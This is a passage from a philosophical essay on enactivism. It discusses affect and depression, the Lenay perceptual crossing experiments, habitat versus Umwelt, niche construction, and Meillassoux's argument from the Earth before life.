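The constituting reading is harder to apply. If affect settles what there is to do, a depressed person who feels that nothing can be done seems to be right, and a friend who says "you could still come for a walk" seems to be wrong. Few clinicians would accept that. The bacterium that swims towards a useless chemical raised the same difficulty, and the same kind of answer is available here. Gauld and colleagues hold that the anxious person's sense-making goes wrong because it fails to meet that person's own needs. The depressed person can be mistaken by this standard, but it also means that some possibilities, such as the walk, remain when the person can't feel them.

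### What a description can establish

A sincere report of depression is good evidence of how things seem to the person. It can also reveal a difference that researchers had not thought to look for. Durgin and colleagues discuss Susan Barry, who was born cross-eyed and learned to use both eyes together only in middle age. She said she had never before experienced depth, and that trees now seemed to fill a volume of space. Many vision scientists thought she was confused, because moving one's head provides information about depth even with one eye closed.

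A later experiment made Barry's report look more reasonable. People judged the distance between two puffs of polyester hanging in a plain chamber. They were much more accurate with both eyes open and their heads still than with one eye open and their heads moving. With one eye, moving their heads hardly improved their average estimates. Barry's description didn't prove that she had lacked an experience of empty space, and Durgin and colleagues don't find the support conclusive. But her description led to an experiment whose results could have counted against it.

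Descriptions are much poorer evidence of what produces an experience. Hila (2025), in *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction*, mentions patients with parietal lobe damage who cannot detect mismatches between their own movements and what they see, yet report no loss of the sense that they are in control, so their reports miss an important change. Conversely, a person may say that the world has gone grey without seeing colours any differently. Hila proposes combining reports with measures of brain activity, which might show when the two diverge. But a brain measure, like a report, doesn't by itself show whether it reflects perception or judgement.

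The sentence "there is nothing out there for me" therefore has two possible explanations. Depression may change the environment the person perceives, so that possibilities no longer show up. Or the person may perceive the same possibilities as before but expect less from them and lack the motivation to act. Many enactivists would reject this choice, because they think perceiving, judging and wanting are aspects of one activity. That may be true of ordinary life, but if even a laboratory experiment couldn't separate them, then neither the hill's apparent steepness nor depression could be evidence that affect shapes perception rather than judgment or motivation.

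### What would tell the two explanations apart

The best test of whether a backpack changes how steep a hill looks would combine a believable cover story with the El Greco argument. Suppose that people normally see slopes as 1.5 times as steep as they are, and that a heavy backpack raises this to 1.8 times. A 15° hill would look like 22.5° without the backpack and 27° with it, so people wearing it should give higher estimates even if they had no idea why they were wearing it. If they instead adjusted a second hill until it looked as steep as the first, both groups should set it to 15°, because the exaggeration would apply equally to both hills. If the backpack affects only judgement, a good cover story should remove the difference in estimates, as it did for Durgin's group. A difference that remained despite the cover story but disappeared when people matched one hill with another would be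 strong evidence that the load changes how the hill looks.

Depressed people may fail to notice possibilities for action, or they may notice them and not be moved to act. To test this, an experimenter could show people a cluttered room and ask them to find everything they could use to reach a high shelf. Depressed people often think slowly, so the test would need a comparison task, such as finding everything blue. If they did as well as others on the colours but missed objects such as a stool or a crate, and still missed them when the experimenter offered a generous reward, that would suggest they were not noticing the possibilities. If they did as well as others once the reward was offered, low motivation would be the better explanation.

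Depressed people might also find the stool and the crate as fast as anyone and still say that neither had anything to do with them. Many of the reports Ratcliffe collected are closer to this. Such a result would count against the idea that depression hides what objects can be used for. Colombetti could still argue that a possibility that attracts nobody is only half a possibility, while her opponents could reply that the attraction was always in the person. The comparison with food gives her limited support, because what is good for someone depends on that person's state. But a friend in the same room can point to the stool, and the depressed person can see which stool the friend means.

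## Two people in one virtual space: how agents with their own environments share one

When the friend points to the stool, both people assume there is one stool in the room. An enactivist has to explain how there can be only one, because if each person enacts their own environment, and the stool as each perceives it is part of that environment, there seem to be two stools.

Suppose two people argue about whether a stool is safe to stand on. They can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing, since someone who says it is raining in Leeds does not contradict someone who says it is dry in York. If each person were describing only a stool in their own environment, both could be right. Turning the stool over to show a cracked leg would not correct anybody, because the crack would be in only one of their environments. A bacterium can be wrong about food by the standard of its own survival,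 but that standard applies to one organism at a time, so it can't make two people right or wrong about one stool.

McGann (2014), in *Enacting a social ecology*, warns that describing environments relative to agents can seem to lead to "an unwanted solipsism", in which each organism lives in a world of its own. Feiten, Holland and Chemero (2020), in *Worlds Apart?*, write that ecological psychologists, who continue James Gibson's work, have suspected enactivists of this solipsism. Enactivists generally want to keep a common world as well as each agent's own. Stapleton (2022), in *Enacting Environments*, writes that a person knows a very different world from a butterfly's even though both live in the "same" world (Stapleton's quotation marks).

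Gibson's own answer was that perceivers move. Two people cannot look from the same point at once, but they can swap places, and each can then see what the other saw. This deals with differences in viewpoint but not with differences between bodies, because a bee that hovered where the walker's eyes had been would still not see the walker's meadow. McGann therefore treats sharing as a matter of degree, so that two agents share an environment to the extent that they can perceive and act on it in similar ways.

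Having similar environments doesn't seem to be enough for two agents to share one, though. Guests in two identical hotel rooms perceive and do much the same things, but if one of them breaks the bedside lamp, the other can go on reading. For agents to share an environment, what one does has to be able to change what the other encounters. A well-known experiment isolates this condition almost completely.

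### Finding somebody by touch

The experiment comes from Charles Lenay's group in Compiègne, which also built the photocell device. Malika Auvray, Lenay and John Stewart reported it in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (2009). *PCE simulation toolkit* (2023) traces the idea to a study of infants who saw their mothers on a video screen. The infants became distressed when the screen showed a recording instead of the live picture, so they seem to have noticed that their mothers were no longer responding to them.

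Lenay and Stewart (2012), in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, describe the set-up in detail. Two blindfolded people sit in separate rooms. Each moves a computer mouse with one hand and rests a finger of the other hand on a set of small pins. The mouse moves an avatar, 4 pixels wide, along a line 600 pixels long whose ends join up, so that nobody ever reaches an edge. When the avatar overlaps with something, the pins rise. They rise in the same way whatever it is, and each person can meet three things:

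- the partner's avatar, in which case both people feel the contact;
- a copy of the partner's avatar, which stays 50 pixels to the right of it and makes exactly the same movements, but which only the person who touches it feels;
- a fixed object, which the partner cannot feel at all.

Participants had to click whenever they thought they had met the other person. They knew there would be a moving object, but not that it copied their partner's movements. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* (2022) compares a meeting of avatars to eye contact, and touching the copy to looking at someone who is looking away.

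Ten pairs took part. Lenay and Stewart sorted the clicks by what the person had touched in the two seconds before, and compared them with how often people touched each thing:

| | Partner's avatar | Copy | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Share of contacts | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Clicks relative to contacts | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

Two-thirds of the clicks were right, but although people could tell moving things from fixed ones, there is no sign that they could tell their partner from the copy. The bottom row shows that they clicked about as readily on the copy as on the partner. The partner accounted for 78 per cent of their contacts with moving things and 74 per cent of the clicks that followed such contacts. Someone who clicked at random after touching anything that moved would have done just as well.

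They succeeded because they met their partner so often, which Lenay and Stewart explain by how people search. People who feel something on the line tend to turn back to find it again. When two avatars cross, both people feel the contact, both turn back, and they cross again. When one person crosses the copy, only that person turns back, because the partner has felt nothing. The partner keeps exploring, so the copy soon moves away. The pair therefore tends to settle into crossing back and forth around a point that may itself drift along the line. In mathematics, an attractor is a pattern that a system tends to settle into.

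People clicked when they had felt many contacts with something whose position they couldn't pin down. They seldom clicked after few contacts, or after many contacts with something that stayed put. This rule is sensible because another person is likely to keep moving and stay close by. It fails if the partner is exploring a fixed object 50 pixels away, because the copy then moves back and forth right where the first person is. In Lenay and Stewart's summary, "individuals fail whereas the collective action succeeds".

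### Whether the interaction is part of recognising someone

Enactivists took this to show that social understanding can consist partly of interaction, rather than happening inside each person. *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* (Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues, 2016) sets out an individualist reading of the same results. On this reading, each person clicks when they judge that something is moving, and the interaction affects only how often each kind of contact occurs. The interaction can't be part of the judgement, on this view, because people also click on the copy, which doesn't respond to them.

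The individualist is right about each person's judgement that somebody is there. An angler who can't tell cod from haddock will still bring home mostly cod from waters where most of the fish are cod, and nobody would say that the waters were part of the angler's ability to recognise them. But the cod were there before the angler arrived, whereas the two people in the experiment produced their own frequent meetings. Neither person's behaviour alone explains why more than half of all contacts were with the partner. Interaction is a constitutive factor in the pair's finding each other, but at most an enabling factor in one person's judgement.

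In 2007, Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed a theory they called participatory sense-making, drawing on early results from Lenay's group, which first published on the experiment in 2006. According to the theory, people who interact affect how each other makes sense of things, and together they can make sense of things in ways that neither could alone. With Shaun Gallagher, they later specified what counts as a social interaction. At least two autonomous agents must regulate their coupling with each other, the coupling must tend to sustain itself, and it must not destroy either agent's autonomy. For example, when two people try to pass in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side, their attempts to end the encounter keep it going.

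The original experiment supports only part of this theory. The coupling between the two people sustains itself and influences what both do. But two short computer programs that turned back after every contact would keep meeting in the same way, and neither would have anything to gain or lose. The frequent meetings therefore don't require sense-making, whether individual or participatory. Enactivists need evidence about what participants are aware of to support the claim that people understand something together that they could not understand alone.

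### Clearer signs of the other person

In a later version, Lenay and Stewart gave each of the three things its own sound, a car horn, a lorry horn or a bicycle bell. Twenty people had to identify their partner's sound. In half of the two-minute sessions, the moving object replayed the partner's movements from an earlier session instead of copying them live. Participants matched all three sounds correctly in 60 of 80 cases, and their success rose from 65 per cent in the first session to 85 per cent in the last. Almost everyone identified the fixed object, so guessing between the other two would have been right half the time. When each contact had a recognisable sound, then, individuals could tell from the pattern of interaction who was responding to them. Deschamps and colleagues point out that the experimenters, not the interaction, supplied the sounds, which makes the result less useful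 to enactivists.

Tom Froese, Hiroyuki Iizuka and Takashi Ikegami made a different change in 2014, telling pairs to cooperate and allowing each person only one click per trial. Deschamps and colleagues report that people now clicked mostly on their partner and distinguished the partner from the copy without any added sounds. When both were right, they often clicked at nearly the same time, although neither could tell that the other had clicked. These trials also involved more turn-taking, and people reported a clear experience of the other's presence. A 2017 study of the same version, *A Sensorimotor Signature of the Transition to Conscious Social Perception*, links the moment when people become aware of each other to how they coordinate active and passive touch.

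*The Feeling Is Mutual* (2020) adds the result most favourable to enactivism. A clear sense of the other person was associated with trials in which both people recognised each other, but not with trials in which only one did. If recognition were entirely a private judgement, we might expect a person who had correctly found their partner to have much the same experience whether or not the partner had noticed them.

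An individualist can reply that some interactions give people better evidence than others. A long exchange with regular turns gives both people good evidence, so both click correctly and feel sure. Mutual recognition and a clear experience would then have the same cause, and neither would be part of the other. That explanation is plausible, but even if it is correct, the best evidence of another person's presence is something two people produce together, so the participatory theory is right about that much. Showing anything stronger would require an experiment that varied whether the partner recognised each person while holding the quality of that person's input constant.

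More recent work has concentrated on new uses and equipment. *ShareYourReality* (2024) draws on the experiment to study touch and control in virtual reality, and restates the original finding that people were not significantly more likely to click on an avatar than on its copy. *An open-source perceptual crossing device for investigating brain dynamics during human interaction* (2024) describes a device for studying brain activity during the task. Brain recordings might show when a pair begins to coordinate, but they are unlikely to settle this dispute, because both sides expect brains to behave differently when somebody responds.

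### An object that both can feel

In all these versions, the participants look for each other. To disagree about a stool, people also need to perceive some third thing and realise that the other person perceives it too. Deschamps and colleagues studied this by having 24 students work in pairs on a looped line of 400 pixels, which contained three fixed objects. Both people could feel one of these objects, and each could also feel one that the other could not. After exploring for a minute, they had to click on the object they could both feel.

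In every condition, people chose the shared object more often than anything else. They had also spent more time around it and met each other there more often. Deschamps and colleagues explain this by extending the account of the original experiment. A fixed object gives a person a reason to stay nearby, and so does a responsive partner, but both people have both reasons only at the shared object. The researchers regard this as a simple form of joint attention, in which people attend to something together and know that they are doing so.

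The mistakes are more informative than the successes. When every contact felt the same, people chose the location of their partner's private object in about 9 per cent of choices. The person who clicked there could feel only the partner at that spot, and had apparently mistaken the partner for an object. In 71 per cent of these cases, the partner chose the same spot, so both people had wrongly concluded that they were sharing an object. Deschamps and colleagues say that the pair had constructed a sense together, "even if that sense was here erroneous".

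But both members of a pair could be wrong about what they shared, which would be impossible if their joint activity determined it. They had interacted, coordinated their movements and reached agreement, yet only one person could feel anything there. An enactivist can't explain the mistake as a failure of coordination, because the pair coordinated well enough to reach the same place. Giving each individual better information nearly removed the problem. In another condition, where four pins signalled the partner and a different four signalled a fixed object, only one trial in 96 led to this mistake.

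The pair could also have discovered the mistake themselves if one person had stayed away while the other searched the spot alone. Finding nothing there, the searcher would have known that the earlier contacts had come from the partner. Enactivists would hope to see errors corrected in this active, cooperative way. This method works only because an object on the line stays where it is, and remains shared or private, when one person leaves.

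It stayed there because the experimenters' program kept it there. The program supplied the line, joined its ends, tracked both avatars on it and made both people feel a contact when the avatars overlapped. If it had given each person a separate line, they could have turned back as often as they liked without ever meeting. So these experiments help explain how people find out that they share a space and what they have in common there, but not how there comes to be one space for them to share.

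The objection was that agents who each enact an environment could not perceive the same thing. These two people could because they shared a structure that neither of them had enacted. Enactivists can correctly reply that the program supplied only positions, and that a list of positions does not contain a partner. This matters for what the participants experienced, but it does not change what allowed them to perceive the same thing.

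### Habitat and Umwelt

Edward Baggs and Anthony Chemero suggested in 2018 that enactivists and followers of Gibson's ecological approach were using "environment" for different things. Gibson's followers have mainly described habitats, and enactivists Umwelten. A habitat consists of the resources that surroundings offer to "a typical, or ideal, member of a species", while an Umwelt is "the meaningful, lived surroundings of a given individual" (both quoted in James 2020, *Bringing Forth Within*). Baggs and Chemero recommend combining "an enactive story of agency, and an ecological story of the environment" (quoted in Segundo-Ortin 2020, *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*).

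They also treat affordances differently at the two levels. In a habitat, affordances are resources that can persist for generations and influence how a species evolves. In an Umwelt, they exist only while a particular animal lives, and they change as it gains or loses skills. For instance, only people who know a newspaper's language can read it, so someone who learns the language gains a new affordance even though the newspaper has not changed.

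Learning is a good reason to want both levels. Chemero had defined affordances as relations between an animal's abilities and features of its environment. James reports the objection that if an affordance exists only once the animal has the matching ability, the animal can't acquire that ability by practising on the affordance. A child learning to read, for example, needs a page that is readable before she can read it.

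Under this distinction, the friend and the depressed person have different Umwelten, since the stool attracts only one of them. But they share a habitat, which contains one stool with a cracked leg. When they argue about whether the stool is safe, they are arguing about the habitat, and either can show the other the crack.

The answer is incomplete because a habitat contains resources for a typical member of the species. Suppose the stool will hold a person of 70 kg but not one of 110 kg. A description of what it offers a typical human leaves out the danger to the heavier person. That danger also doesn't depend on how the stool figures in the person's lived surroundings, because the stool would collapse even under someone who had never doubted it. Baggs and Chemero need to allow for affordances that belong to one individual whether or not that individual has noticed them, much as a bacterium's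 environment has to include poison it doesn't detect.

A dog and its owner can pull at opposite ends of one stick, even though on this definition they have different habitats. A shared habitat explains why two people find so many of the same things useful, but sharing in general can't depend on it. Gastelum (2020), in *Scale Matters*, explains that Baggs and Chemero place both a species' habitat and an individual's Umwelt within a physical world that has no meaning in itself, and that parts of this world partly make up each. The dog and its owner can share the stick because it is in their common physical surroundings.

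### Whether enactivists can accept a habitat

By definition, a habitat exists before any individual member of the species and independently of it. But Baggs and Chemero describe it relative to a possible actor, so a human habitat is agent-relative, as a grass stalk's capacity to bear a sleeping bee is, though no single human being enacts it. This is very close to the view that Varela, Thompson and Rosch rejected in 1991, when, as McGann notes, they objected to Gibson's description of affordances as "there to be discovered".

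James thinks enactivists can accept a common habitat because they are already committed to a basic realism. They allow that some structures exist independently of the mind, but add that we make these structures depend on the mind in coming to know them. This addition is hard to understand as a claim about the structures themselves, since learning that a stool has a cracked leg does nothing to the leg. It makes much more sense if it means that people always describe a structure from some point of view and for some purpose. Enactivists can hold that view without giving up a common habitat.

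Enactivists also have their own reasons to want one. Coupling requires an environment for the agent to be coupled to, and James finds what enactivists say about that environment "underwhelming". Segundo-Ortin similarly complains that they leave unclear how an organism gets access to the structures its actions depend on. Corris criticises both schools because neither says much about the structure of the environment beyond how it relates to the typical senses and movements of a species. If Corris is right, enactivists can't fill this gap just by adding the word "habitat".

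Crippen (2020), in *Enactive Pragmatism and Ecological Psychology*, observes that some commentators use a distinction of this kind to avoid the argument over realism. The distinction doesn't really avoid it, because an enactivist who accepts a habitat has accepted that one important kind of environment is there to be discovered. The individual still brings forth an Umwelt, but this can amount to selecting from what is already in the habitat. Gastelum says that when people learn new skills, affordances already potentially present in the habitat become part of their Umwelt. On that account, learning to read brings the newspaper into a person's Umwelt, much as a tick's senses pick out butyric acid.

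The word "Umwelt" raises another difficulty. Feiten and colleagues, who include Chemero, point out that von Uexküll thought an animal's nervous system turns stimuli into signs, combines these into objects and projects them outwards, so the animal doesn't merely select from an objective world. Both enactivists and Gibson's followers reject this kind of inner construction, and it would bring back the worry about private worlds. Baggs and Chemero can avoid this by using the word in their own sense, but then they can't appeal to von Uexküll for the idea that an individual constructs its surroundings. They must rely on the enactivist account of sense-making instead.

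Enactivists can also say that a community, rather than an individual, enacts a habitat. English existed before anyone now alive learned to speak it, and each speaker can make mistakes in it, but it would not exist if nobody had ever spoken. Much of the human habitat, including newspapers, stools and staircases, is similarly the product of what many people have done and go on doing, and newcomers find it already there. On this view, individuals can disagree about their common environment and be corrected, even though that environment is not independent of all agents.

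The idea that a community enacts what its members share works less well for the floor under the stool, or the hardness of the ground below it. Unlike a newspaper, which needs a community of readers, the ground seems to be hard even with nobody there. Whether a community could also have enacted that hardness depends on what enactivists can say about the Earth before there was life on it.

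## Beaver dams and the Earth before life: does an enacted environment need one that is not enacted?

Living things made some of the ground we walk on. Chalk consists mostly of the shells of tiny sea creatures, and earthworms have passed much of the soil in a garden through their bodies. So one way to defend the claim that agents bring forth their environments is to take it literally, as a claim about how organisms change the places where they live.

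### What beavers do to a stream

Beavers fell trees and use them to dam streams. The water rises behind the dam until it covers the entrances to their lodge, which helps to keep wolves out. A pond can outlast the beavers that made it, and their young grow up in it. Biologists who study niche construction argue that such changes affect evolution, because animals born beside a pond face different dangers from animals born beside a brook. In *Bringing forth a world, literally*, Rolla and Figueiredo (2021) point out that spiders, termites and hermit crabs also construct niches, and that microbes, fungi and plants arguably do too.

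Lewontin and Levins had several kinds of case in mind when they said that there is no environment without an organism. An animal's way of life determines which things matter to it, so the stones in a garden belong to the environment of a thrush, which cracks snails on them, but not to that of a woodpecker. Organisms also physically alter their surroundings, as beavers do, and even out fluctuations, as squirrels do by burying nuts for the winter. These cases all show that nobody can describe an animal's environment without studying the animal, but not all of them show that the animal made it, since the thrush did nothing to produce the stones.

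The technical definition of niche construction that Rolla and Figueiredo quote includes moving somewhere else as well as changing something in place. A swallow that flies to Africa for the winter meets this definition, although its flight changes what it encounters and not Africa itself. It seems better to keep the term for physical changes, because otherwise any animal that walks into the shade has constructed a niche.

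The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has criticised biologists for using "construct" in two senses. An organism may cause a change in its surroundings, or it may be part of what it is for them to have some feature. Beavers cause the pond, as a landslide might have done, but its depth is the same whoever measures it, and the pond would still be there in the morning if every beaver died overnight. Whether the pond is a refuge does depend on the animal, because it is a refuge only for those that can swim to an underwater door ahead of their enemies. A pond made by a landslide could be just as good a refuge, and beavers could build one that was no use to them.

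So the literal reading doesn't establish the constituting one. It also seems to need something the builders didn't build. Beavers build a dam out of trees across a stream. Earlier beavers may have shaped the valley, since silt from old ponds can turn into meadows, but those beavers needed a stream too.

### Whether building makes something new

Thompson thinks this understates what niche construction does. He says it makes something new and doesn't just rearrange existing materials. He relies on Konrad Werner's 2020 analysis of niches in terms of their parts, boundaries and locations. On this analysis, an organism's activity helps give its niche those parts and boundaries, so the niche can't have existed before that activity.

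A bear's den shows why this is plausible. The cave is a hole in the rock, but the den includes the bear's bed of leaves and the air it breathes, and arguably excludes a bat on the ceiling that doesn't affect the bear. Nothing in the rock determines what belongs to the den. But a bishop can create a parish by drawing a boundary round three villages without creating the villages. Similarly, Werner's analysis shows that there are no dens without occupants, but not that anyone brought forth the cave.

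Rolla and Figueiredo take "bringing forth a world" literally at three levels. At the first, organisms develop patterns of sensing and moving that give things meaning for them. Critics such as Harry Heft have read enactivism as a form of idealism in which patterns of movement replace ideas, and Rolla and Figueiredo admit that the first level sounds that way on its own. They therefore add a second level, niche construction, which takes place outside anyone's head, and a third, the construction of a social world.

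Their best example is the history of counting. By about 4000 BC, people in the ancient Near East were recording quantities of oil and grain with clay tokens. Later they put the tokens inside hollow clay envelopes and pressed them into the outside, so that three marks stood for three jars. Solid tablets replaced the envelopes, and by about 3100 BC people had begun to write a symbol for the quantity instead of repeating a mark. A mark on clay could now mean that one person owed another three jars of oil. This is a stronger case than the dam, because people made both the object and the practice that gave it a meaning, and there were no debts in nature for them to find. But they did not make the clay itself, which they found on riverbanks.

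Rolla and Figueiredo also revive the account of evolution as natural drift, which Varela, Thompson and Rosch proposed in *The Embodied Mind* as an alternative to adaptationism. In their view, adaptationists treat the environment as a fixed set of problems to which natural selection finds the best solutions. According to natural drift, selection only removes organisms that can't survive and reproduce. Anything good enough stays, and organisms change the conditions that they and others have to meet.

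Bees and flowers illustrate the last point. The ancestors of bees could already see some ultraviolet light, and flowers that reflected more of it had more of their pollen carried. Bees that were more sensitive to it then found more food, so each changed the other's environment. Varela, Thompson and Rosch inferred that regularities in the environment are "not pregiven". They are right about the markings on petals, but sunlight contained ultraviolet before there were bees or flowers. And if selection works by removing organisms that fail, something has to make them fail, which is often another organism but can also be a frost.

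### Crippen's dilemma

*Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould, leaves a trail of slime as it searches for food and then avoids the ground it has covered. Crippen uses it to argue that an organism can construct an environment without making realism false. The slime mould produces the barriers that guide it, but they remain after it moves on. Crippen takes this view from the American pragmatist John Dewey. Realists had complained that constructivists credit things with traits that don't belong to them. Dewey answered that his critics had the wrong tense, because activity gives things traits that *did not* belong to them before but really do afterwards.

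In *Enactivism: a newish name for mostly old ideas?*, Crippen (2024) turns this into a dilemma. If enacting an environment mainly means altering what is outside the organism, then Dewey said it a century ago and Gibson's followers can agree with it, so enactivists lose the main thing that is supposed to set them apart. But if the construction is mostly inside the organism, as Thompson seemed to imply in 2007 when he wrote that the nervous system creates meaning, then the critics who accuse enactivists of confining each creature to a private world have a point.

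Enactivists can reply that Crippen has left out the view they actually hold. When sucrose became food, nobody altered the sugar and nothing inside the bacterium made a picture of it. One of Crippen's own examples works the same way. If someone develops a peanut allergy late in life, peanuts become dangerous to that person. The peanuts have not changed, but the danger is real whatever the person believes. Crippen counts this as a change in the world because a relation has changed. That is reasonable, but it is the kind of change a woman undergoes when her sibling has a child and she becomes an aunt. It is very different from building a dam, which physically alters the surroundings.

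This answer avoids committing enactivists to private worlds, but it doesn't distinguish their view from Gibson's. He would have accepted the peanut's danger and called it a negative affordance. To disagree with him, enactivists have to say that agents help constitute things he thought already existed, such as surfaces and edges. A claim that strong should have implications for the time before agents existed.

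### A crystal older than any known life

Organisms have changed the whole planet. Around 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen released by bacteria began to build up in the air. It was probably poisonous to much of the life at the time, though animals later came to depend on it. But the bacteria made this oxygen by splitting water molecules, and the Earth had water before it had bacteria.

Geologists working in the Jack Hills of Western Australia have found crystals of the mineral zircon that are about 4.4 billion years old. The oldest widely accepted fossils are nearly a billion years younger. The crystals carry their own clock. A zircon takes in some uranium as it forms but almost no lead, and half of any quantity of uranium-238 turns into lead-206 in 4.47 billion years. After *t* billion years, the number of these lead atoms for each remaining uranium atom is therefore

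2^(*t*/4.47) − 1.

For a crystal 4.4 billion years old, this comes to about 0.98, or 98 atoms of lead for every 100 of uranium. A geologist works backwards from the ratio to the date.

The French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux built an argument on results like this in *After Finitude* (2006). His target was what he called correlationism, the view that we can never consider the world apart from its relation to thought, or thought apart from its relation to the world. The motto that Varela, Thompson and Rosch borrowed from Merleau-Ponty, on which subject and world are inseparable, comes very close to it. Meillassoux wrote about thought and not about enaction, but his argument is easy to adapt:

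1. Scientists make true statements about events before there was life, such as the formation of the Earth.
2. These statements are about the events themselves, and not just about present evidence or about what scientists agree on.
3. When the events happened, there was no agent to whom they could appear or matter.
4. So the events happened, and had the features that scientists ascribe to them, outside any relation to an agent.
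5. So a world doesn't exist only together with an agent.

The Earth before life poses a different problem from things that go unobserved today. Rolla and Figueiredo remark that the chairs in the next room stay there when everyone leaves, and that this needn't trouble an enactivist. Meillassoux had anticipated the comparison. When a vase falls in an empty house, the world already has observers in it, so one can treat the fall as a gap in what they perceive. Before life there were no perceptions, so an event could not be a gap in them. The relation between agents and their surroundings had not started, and scientists can estimate when it did.

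A follower of Kant might say that the conditions that make experience possible are not events with dates, so it makes no sense to ask what happened before them. Meillassoux answered that a subject has a point of view only by having a body, and that bodies come into existence at particular times. Enactivists are less able than Kant to resist this reply, since they have insisted for more than thirty years that there is no mind without a living body.

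The remaining option is to deny the second step and say that the Earth formed 4.5 billion years ago "for us". But would it have formed then if nobody had ever evolved to find out? If so, "for us" adds nothing to the claim. If not, geologists are badly mistaken about how the Earth formed.

I think most readers will agree that Meillassoux's argument succeeds against anyone who says that everything depends on agents, but a good deal of enactivism is compatible with it. Nothing was food or shelter before there was life, and a place could be dangerous only to something that could come to harm. It is less clear whether glowing lava was red. On the theory that colours are relations to perceivers, one could say that the lava was already the kind of thing that would look red to people, or that it had no colour until there were eyes. Both answers are consistent with the lava having existed before life.

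### The world that enactivists take for granted

Some critics think enactivists already believe in the independent world they say they deny. According to Rolla and Figueiredo, Paulo De Jesus argued in 2018 that enactivists slip into treating each organism as having a partial view of the world, which implies that all the views are of a single world. De Jesus's later thesis, *Enacting Enaction-Enaction Enacted* (2022), traces the problem to Varela's distinction between an organism's world and its environment. Drawing this distinction means accepting that one physical nature underlies all the different worlds, and that physics and chemistry describe it. De Jesus notes that Thompson once wrote of seeing the world through the "lenses" of those sciences, which suggests that there is a world there to be seen.

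In 1987, Maturana and Varela compared an organism to a navigator who steers a submarine without a periscope and knows nothing of the world outside. The navigator watches dials and pulls levers. Observers on the shore might admire the way the submarine avoids the reefs, but for the navigator there are no reefs, only relations between readings. The comparison illustrates well how an organism can get about without an inner picture of its surroundings, as Maturana and Varela intended. But a navigator who pulled the wrong lever would hit a reef. The reef's position explains why some ways of responding to the dials keep the submarine afloat and others sink it, and this explanation doesn't depend on whether anybody is standing on the shore.

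De Jesus would give up the single nature and accept that there are many worlds, not just many experiences of one. That is at least consistent, but it makes it hard to say which world the zircon formed in, or why scientists from so many different peoples keep arriving at the same date for it.

Enactivists can instead admit the physical surroundings openly, so that nobody can accuse them of assuming these without saying so. Corris does this when she explains enactivism by saying that humans and honeybees share a physical world but perceive very different worlds. On this account, enactivism mainly claims that organisms select their environments from the physical world.

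Rolla and Figueiredo also admit that there is a reality independent of minds, but they try to keep more of the original view. They say that the Earth as an astronomical body doesn't depend on minds but is still not "pregiven", because people describe it using a science that people made. In *The Embodied Mind*, a pregiven world is one whose features "can be specified prior to any cognitive activity". To specify a thing can mean to state what it is, and nobody stated the age of a zircon before there were geologists. It can also mean to determine what the thing is, and uranium decay determined how much lead a zircon contained before anyone existed to measure it. No realist ever believed in a world that was pregiven in the first sense, but the early Earth was pregiven in the second.

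Rolla and Figueiredo are more convincing about the Moon. When the Apollo 11 astronauts landed in 1969, the Moon became part of the human environment in a new way, and it now has footprints and a flag on it. They add that the astronauts obviously didn't build a celestial body. But they also write that reality "does not exist apart from us", because organisms have helped to shape it for so long. The Moon seems to be a good counterexample, since almost all of it is as it would have been if nobody had gone.

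Part of the difficulty comes from how Varela, Thompson and Rosch define their middle way between realism and idealism. They took both realists and idealists to believe in inner representations, which for realists recover an outer world and for idealists project an inner one. On this view, someone who rejects representations is neither a realist nor an idealist. But Gibson rejected representations and was a realist, and Hutto and Myin reject them too. Being right about representation therefore doesn't answer the question about the Earth before life.

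### Noë's access and Thompson's horizon

Noë has the simplest answer to Meillassoux. In his view, perceivers achieve presence, meaning that things show up for them, through skills that give them access to those things. Thinking also gives access, through different skills from those of looking and touching. A geologist who measures the lead in a crystal gets access to an event that nobody could have perceived. The event becomes present to the geologist only then, though it happened long ago.

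This means giving up the 1991 claim that an agent brings forth its own environment, a claim Noë long resisted. The Earth's history before life is no problem for him because he never said that the Earth's existence depended on anyone. He does say that a monkey and a person might occupy the same physical environment and still experience a book differently, because only the person has a form of life in which books have a use. This goes further than the tick's selection of butyric acid, since there would be no books without readers, although the paper and the shelf are there for both the monkey and the person.

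Michael Beaton's *Sensorimotor Direct Realism* (2016) combines the sensorimotor theory with direct realism, a view close to the naive realism that Kim defends. Beaton thinks each theory supplies what the other lacks. The combined view has no difficulty with the past either, since a thing can exist long before anyone perceives it directly. But then "enacting our world", the phrase in Beaton's subtitle, has to mean something like coming into contact with the world.

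Thompson thinks that enactivists needn't retreat this far, because the objection depends on the wrong idea of a world. Following Husserl, he uses "world" to mean the horizon within which anything can have meaning for someone, rather than the universe as a physicist conceives it. An ordinary horizon moves with the walker and contains everything the walker sees. Scientists likewise work inside a world in which they can read instruments and understand each other. Anyone who takes the physicist's nature for the world itself makes what Husserl called a "surreptitious substitution", replacing the reality that people live in with a mathematical abstraction.

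Thompson accepts that nature contains our world, but adds that our world contains nature's intelligibility, or the way nature appears to us. These claims are compatible because they use "contains" in different senses. A guidebook sold in a museum's shop is physically inside the museum, and it also covers every room there, including the shop. If the guidebooks burned, the museum could still stand, but a fire that destroyed the museum would destroy the guidebooks in it too.

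As Thompson uses the word "world", there was nature 4.4 billion years ago but no world. He thinks worlds began with living things rather than with people, because he rejects Heidegger's view that animals are "world poor". A realist can agree with all of this. Thompson can still truly say that "agents bring forth worlds", but this is no longer a claim about rocks.

One could still ask whether nature's intelligibility depends on agents. Nobody understood the zircon while it was forming, but it already had a ratio of lead to uranium from which someone could work out its age. In that respect it was like the grass stalk that can bear a sleeping bee. Intelligibility began with minds if it means that someone actually understands, but the zircon always had it if it means that a thing can be understood. Geologists could hardly have dated the crystal if it had acquired that ratio only when they looked.

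Thompson's view that perceivers help to constitute shapes and boundaries is a stronger claim. He could mean that perceivers settle which boundaries matter to them. But the zircon's boundary had physical effects before there was anyone to perceive it. Geologists can date the crystal only because most of the lead stayed inside. Its surface separated that lead from the surrounding minerals for billions of years without help from any agent, so Gibson was right that at least this edge was already there.

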